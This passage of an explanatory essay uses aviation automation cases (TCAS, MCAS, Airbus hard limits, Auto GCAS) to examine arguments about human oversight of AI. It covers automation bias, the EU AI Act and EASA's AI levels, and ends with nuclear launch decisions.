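Obeying a false RA also does limited harm. An aircraft that follows a false "climb" from level flight for 25 seconds ends up about 460 feet too high, and one on approach has to go around. With the invented values used earlier, and a harm of 1 for an unneeded manoeuvre, obeying RAs remains the better policy until there are about 311 false alarms for every real one. The example assumed 99 false alarms per real one, so interference would have to triple the false alarms everywhere before obeying them became the worse policy.

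If crew after crew near one airport reports, on the same morning, an aircraft that nobody else can see, the next RA there is probably false as well. An individual pilot is unlikely to notice the pattern, but controllers hear every report. It would make more sense for the authorities to stop the source, or to suspend the duty to follow RAs in a defined area for a few hours, than to let each crew decide. Suspending the duty has risks, particularly in airspace where two aircraft have just collided.

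On some Airbuses, the autopilot can fly RAs, so it would begin a false manoeuvre without waiting for the crew, though they could still take over. An attack that suppresses RAs is worse than a false RA, whether the autopilot or the crew flies the manoeuvre, because the pilots receive no command to follow or reject.

### More human authority or better automation

In each of these cases the computers did roughly what their designers had specified, given the data they had. The designers had not planned for spikes 1.2 seconds apart, two sensors stuck at similar values, or a transmitter that imitates an aircraft. They had considered a false activation of MCAS, but relied on the pilot to counter it. Redundancy helped where the failures were independent, but the MAX's second sensor did not help because MCAS did not use it.

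The urgent measures mostly relied on crews to act. Regulators gave Airbus crews a procedure for switching off air data units and reminded MAX crews of the cutout switches. The results were very different because the Lufthansa crew had almost an hour, a stable aircraft and engineers to ask, while the Ethiopian crew had about three minutes after the first activation. The switches the Ethiopian crew had been told to use also left them dependent on a manual trim wheel they could not turn.

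Most of the lasting fixes improved the automation. Airbus changed the filter and the detection of blocked sensors, and regulators did not require a general override of its hard limits. That decision was reasonable for Qantas 72, since a pilot could hardly have found and pressed a button during a command that lasted less than two seconds. It is less obviously right for Lufthansa 1829, where a clearly marked switch could have ended the problem within minutes. But such a switch would also let a confused crew turn off a working protection, as happened at the start of the AirAsia 8501 accident.

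For the 737 MAX, regulators wanted both better software and pilots who could counter its errors. The software now stops MCAS from acting on one bad sensor. Pilots now know about the system and can hold the nose up with the column even if it acts wrongly. That knowledge and control matter more if the software has a flaw that nobody has found.

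## How these cases are used in arguments about human oversight of AI

Laws and policies on artificial intelligence often call for a "human in the loop", a person who can approve, correct or stop an automated system's decisions. People who doubt that this makes a system safe often cite aviation, where highly trained humans have worked with automation for decades.

### Airbus, Boeing and two missile systems

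*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. A person with this bias may miss a danger because the machine gave no alert, or follow the machine's instruction when it is wrong.

Kahn and colleagues use Airbus's hard limits and Boeing's soft ones to show how design affects automation bias. They judge that either philosophy can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to pilots. Boeing may have broken its own principle of designing for pilots' past training and experience when it added MCAS without explaining it properly.

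This verdict is compatible with the accident rates, which don't show whether hard or soft limits are safer. Kahn and colleagues also cite the popularity of both manufacturers' aircraft, but that is weak evidence about safety. In their Airbus example, Air France 447, the crew failed to act on a correct stall warning, so it is not a clear case of trusting a machine too much. Kahn and colleagues blame a flurry of alerts and the loss of flying skill, which are real problems but different from excessive trust.

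The report's comparison with two military systems is more useful. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track incoming aircraft and missiles, and can fire without human input while a person supervises. The Army made automatic engagement the default. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people. In some, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target.

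The US Navy trained its crews to question the output of the Aegis combat system. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported that it was military and descending.

Four incidents cannot show which policy is safer, but they show that a person with the power to refuse can accept a machine's wrong output and reject a correct one. A third kind of failure is following a command too weakly, which was the most common error in pilots' responses to TCAS in European radar data.

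### Oversight that exists only on paper

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found evidence that people cannot do what the policies ask. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes him as saying that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review. Green also argues that requiring oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable, because officials can point to the person who is supposed to catch the errors.

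Green wants government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review both. TCAS regulators had evidence of this kind, because researchers could measure how often crews comply and simulate what happens when they do not.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), describe a related mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers make this mistake when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses, as if the strengths of the two would simply combine. Crootof and colleagues want the law to regulate the human and the machine as one system. ICAO's approach to TCAS comes close to this, since it covers the equipment, the pilot's response, the training and what the controller should do.

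They also point out that humans have several roles, some of which have little to do with accuracy. A person may be there to give reasons for a decision, to slow it down, or to treat someone with dignity. Someone who is refused a benefit might reasonably want a human to hear the case even if the human makes slightly more mistakes. Aviation offers little guidance on these roles because passengers mainly want to arrive safely.

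### The moral crumple zone

A human in the loop can also end up taking the blame for a system over which they had limited control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2016) compares the operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), a popular account of the idea, presents Air France 447 as the clearest example. The choice is arguable, because the co-pilot's inputs stalled the aircraft, though automation had left him with little practice for that situation. The 737 MAX fits the idea better. Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots to stop a false activation of MCAS, yet most pilots did not know it existed.

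Rules about priority can make this problem worse or better. ICAO requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory but still holds the pilot in command responsible for the flight, so pilots can be held responsible for a manoeuvre they did not choose. The British rule on TCAS treats controllers more fairly, because it ends their responsibility for separation once a pilot leaves the clearance to follow an advisory. *Humans Outside the Loop*, an article in a law and technology journal, proposes a similar change for AI that would move liability from the people who supervise a system to those who create it.

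The MAX crashes also appear in arguments about companies' incentives. After Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty to fraud, in a deal that a judge later rejected, the Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing’s Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) compared the company with AI developers racing to be first. The article calls MCAS an autopilot, although it worked only when the autopilot was off. The comparison supports outside checks on a developer's safety claims, but it has little bearing on whether a human or a machine should have priority.

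### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output in any particular situation, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

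Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft. Article 108 instead amends European aviation law so that new aviation rules must take the Act's requirements into account. EASA proposed detailed specifications for this purpose in November 2025. Its scheme divides AI by how much authority the machine has:

| Level | What the AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather and analyse information | Decides and acts |
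| 1B | Helps choose an action | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Acts automatically as the user directs | Oversees it and can override it at any time |
| 2B | Shares the task and acts under supervision | Oversees it and can override it at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Monitors it remotely as a safeguard |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Takes no part |

These levels do not apply to the systems that already have priority over pilots, because those systems are conventional software, but trying to classify them shows where the scheme is weak. TCAS would be at level 1B because the pilot flies the manoeuvre, even though a rule requires the pilot to obey. Auto GCAS would qualify for level 2 because the pilot can cancel a recovery, even though the pilot it saves may be unconscious. An Airbus hard limit is closest to level 3 for the one decision it controls, because it has no override.

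The news site Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build the general requirements into the rules for each part of aviation. The first proposal covers only levels 1 and 2. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, on the drone regulation blog 120magl, it excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. It also excludes systems that keep learning in service. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that explores level 3 for the first time, with comments due by 12 August.

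EASA's 2024 concept paper had set a stricter limit. For models trained on labelled examples, the agency would at first accept only components below the two highest assurance levels, which aviation uses for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. This limit works only if the developer rates the danger correctly. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", and a component with that rating would fall within the limit.

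It is less clear when EASA will approve the higher levels. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the head of training at a flight school says the agency expects no approvals at levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at level 3B until 2050. His account of EASA's plans is somewhat surprising, given that a proposal already sets requirements for level 2.

The same article quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as saying that humans "must remain the sole decision-making authority". This is stricter than IFALPA's position on TCAS, which is that pilots should always follow its commands. The association also objects to "black box" systems. If its objection is to opaque AI, the two positions are compatible, because engineers can trace why TCAS gave a command.

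EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic. The same paper would still exempt some AI tools from formal qualification if someone independently verifies everything they produce. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a talk on nuclear regulation, explains why that independence is easily lost. Reviewers who routinely see the AI's answer before forming their own view may assume that nothing is wrong when the AI flags no problems. They would be a better check if they reached their own conclusion before comparing it with the AI's.

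### The argument from aviation

Kahn and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident, and call for better human and technical safeguards. Aviation also supports a stronger argument:

1. A human decision can make an outcome worse than the machine's decision would have.
2. Regulators and air forces have restricted or removed the human decision where they had evidence that this would save lives.
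3. Therefore a human in the loop is not a safety principle in itself, and needs evidence like any other safeguard.

The claim that humans can make things worse is secure, as Überlingen and the simulations of crews that ignored their advisories show.

The claim about regulators needs qualifying, because their evidence varied a great deal and they seldom removed the human completely. The case for obeying TCAS also depends partly on coordination between two crews. An official who reviews an algorithm's decisions on benefits can usually reject one without disrupting a second machine's plan, so that part of the argument does not apply.

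If human intervention sometimes does harm, it still follows that having a human involved does not by itself guarantee safety. This does not show that removing the human is safe, and the 737 MAX crashes show how dangerous automation can be when its designers rely on pilots to correct it.

### Whether flying is too easy a case

One objection is that aviation gave machines priority only in narrow tasks. TCAS chooses from a short list of vertical commands, and Auto GCAS flies one kind of recovery. People also agree on what a collision is, whereas they disagree about whether an algorithm has wrongly refused someone a loan. That disagreement is a good reason not to give the algorithm the final decision on loans, but it does not prove that a human reviewer helps, because without an agreed standard nobody can count the errors the reviewer corrects. MCAS also had a narrow task, so a narrow task is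 not enough to make automation safe.

The physics of flight is also well understood. Engineers could calculate how much height an F-16 needs to pull out of a dive, whereas no comparable laws predict what a model trained on data will do. EASA acknowledges that the behaviour of such models can be hard to describe fully in requirements. But the benefit of TCAS depends on pilots as well as physics, and researchers had to measure how pilots respond. They could measure human reviewers of AI similarly, by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch.

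Testing is a more serious difficulty. Lincoln Laboratory could simulate 500,000 encounters because radar had recorded how aircraft move. An AI system that handles open-ended requests will meet situations that nobody has recorded, and some people will look for inputs that make it fail. Aviation's tests also missed the data spikes that upset the Qantas A330, but the aircraft's limits on load and pitch still held. Developers who cannot sample failures in advance can still limit the harm from one wrong decision.

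Unneeded manoeuvres also usually do little harm. An aircraft that follows a false TCAS command may lose a few hundred feet of altitude or have to repeat its approach, whereas shooting down an airliner is irreversible. This objection does limit how far the aviation cases apply, but a single job can include decisions on both sides of that limit. A bank's software might freeze a suspicious payment for an hour without asking anyone, but leave a person to decide whether to close the customer's account.

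Auto GCAS returns control within seconds, so the pilot can correct anything the recovery disturbed. Hard flight-envelope limits can stay in force for a whole flight, unless failures remove them, but they leave the pilot free to fly within them. Software that ranks job applicants all year never returns the task to a person, and a small bias can go on affecting people unnoticed. A few seconds of automatic recovery are therefore poor evidence for giving a machine continuous control. The reply is that continuous control needs different evidence, such as regular audits of results over months, and that a reviewer who sees one case at a time could miss the same bias.

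### Nuclear launch

All five objections apply fully to a decision to launch nuclear weapons. A computer would have to interpret an adversary's intentions as well as track missiles. Too few nuclear attacks have occurred to build an encounter model. An adversary might also change its behaviour to deceive the system, and a launch is irreversible.

In the earlier inequality, the share of alarms that must be real depends heavily on how much harm a false alarm does. With the same invented values, if an unneeded manoeuvre does 1 unit of harm, machine priority is worthwhile when more than about 0.3 percent of alarms are real. If acting on a false alarm is as bad as the disaster, more than 76 percent must be real. For missile alarms even that threshold is too low, because firing back does not stop missiles that are already on their way.

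In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more missiles than the few on his screen, and he reported a false alarm. He was right, and he had used knowledge that the system lacked. One success does not show that officers would usually judge correctly, and Petrov's report was only one step in the process for deciding whether to launch.

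People can also cause false alarms. Kahn and colleagues attribute Hawaii's mistaken alert about an incoming missile to a badly designed menu. Requiring a human decision before launch is still the better rule, because a hasty launch in response to a false warning could start a war. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. For that control to be meaningful, the person deciding needs time, independent information and a real possibility of saying no.
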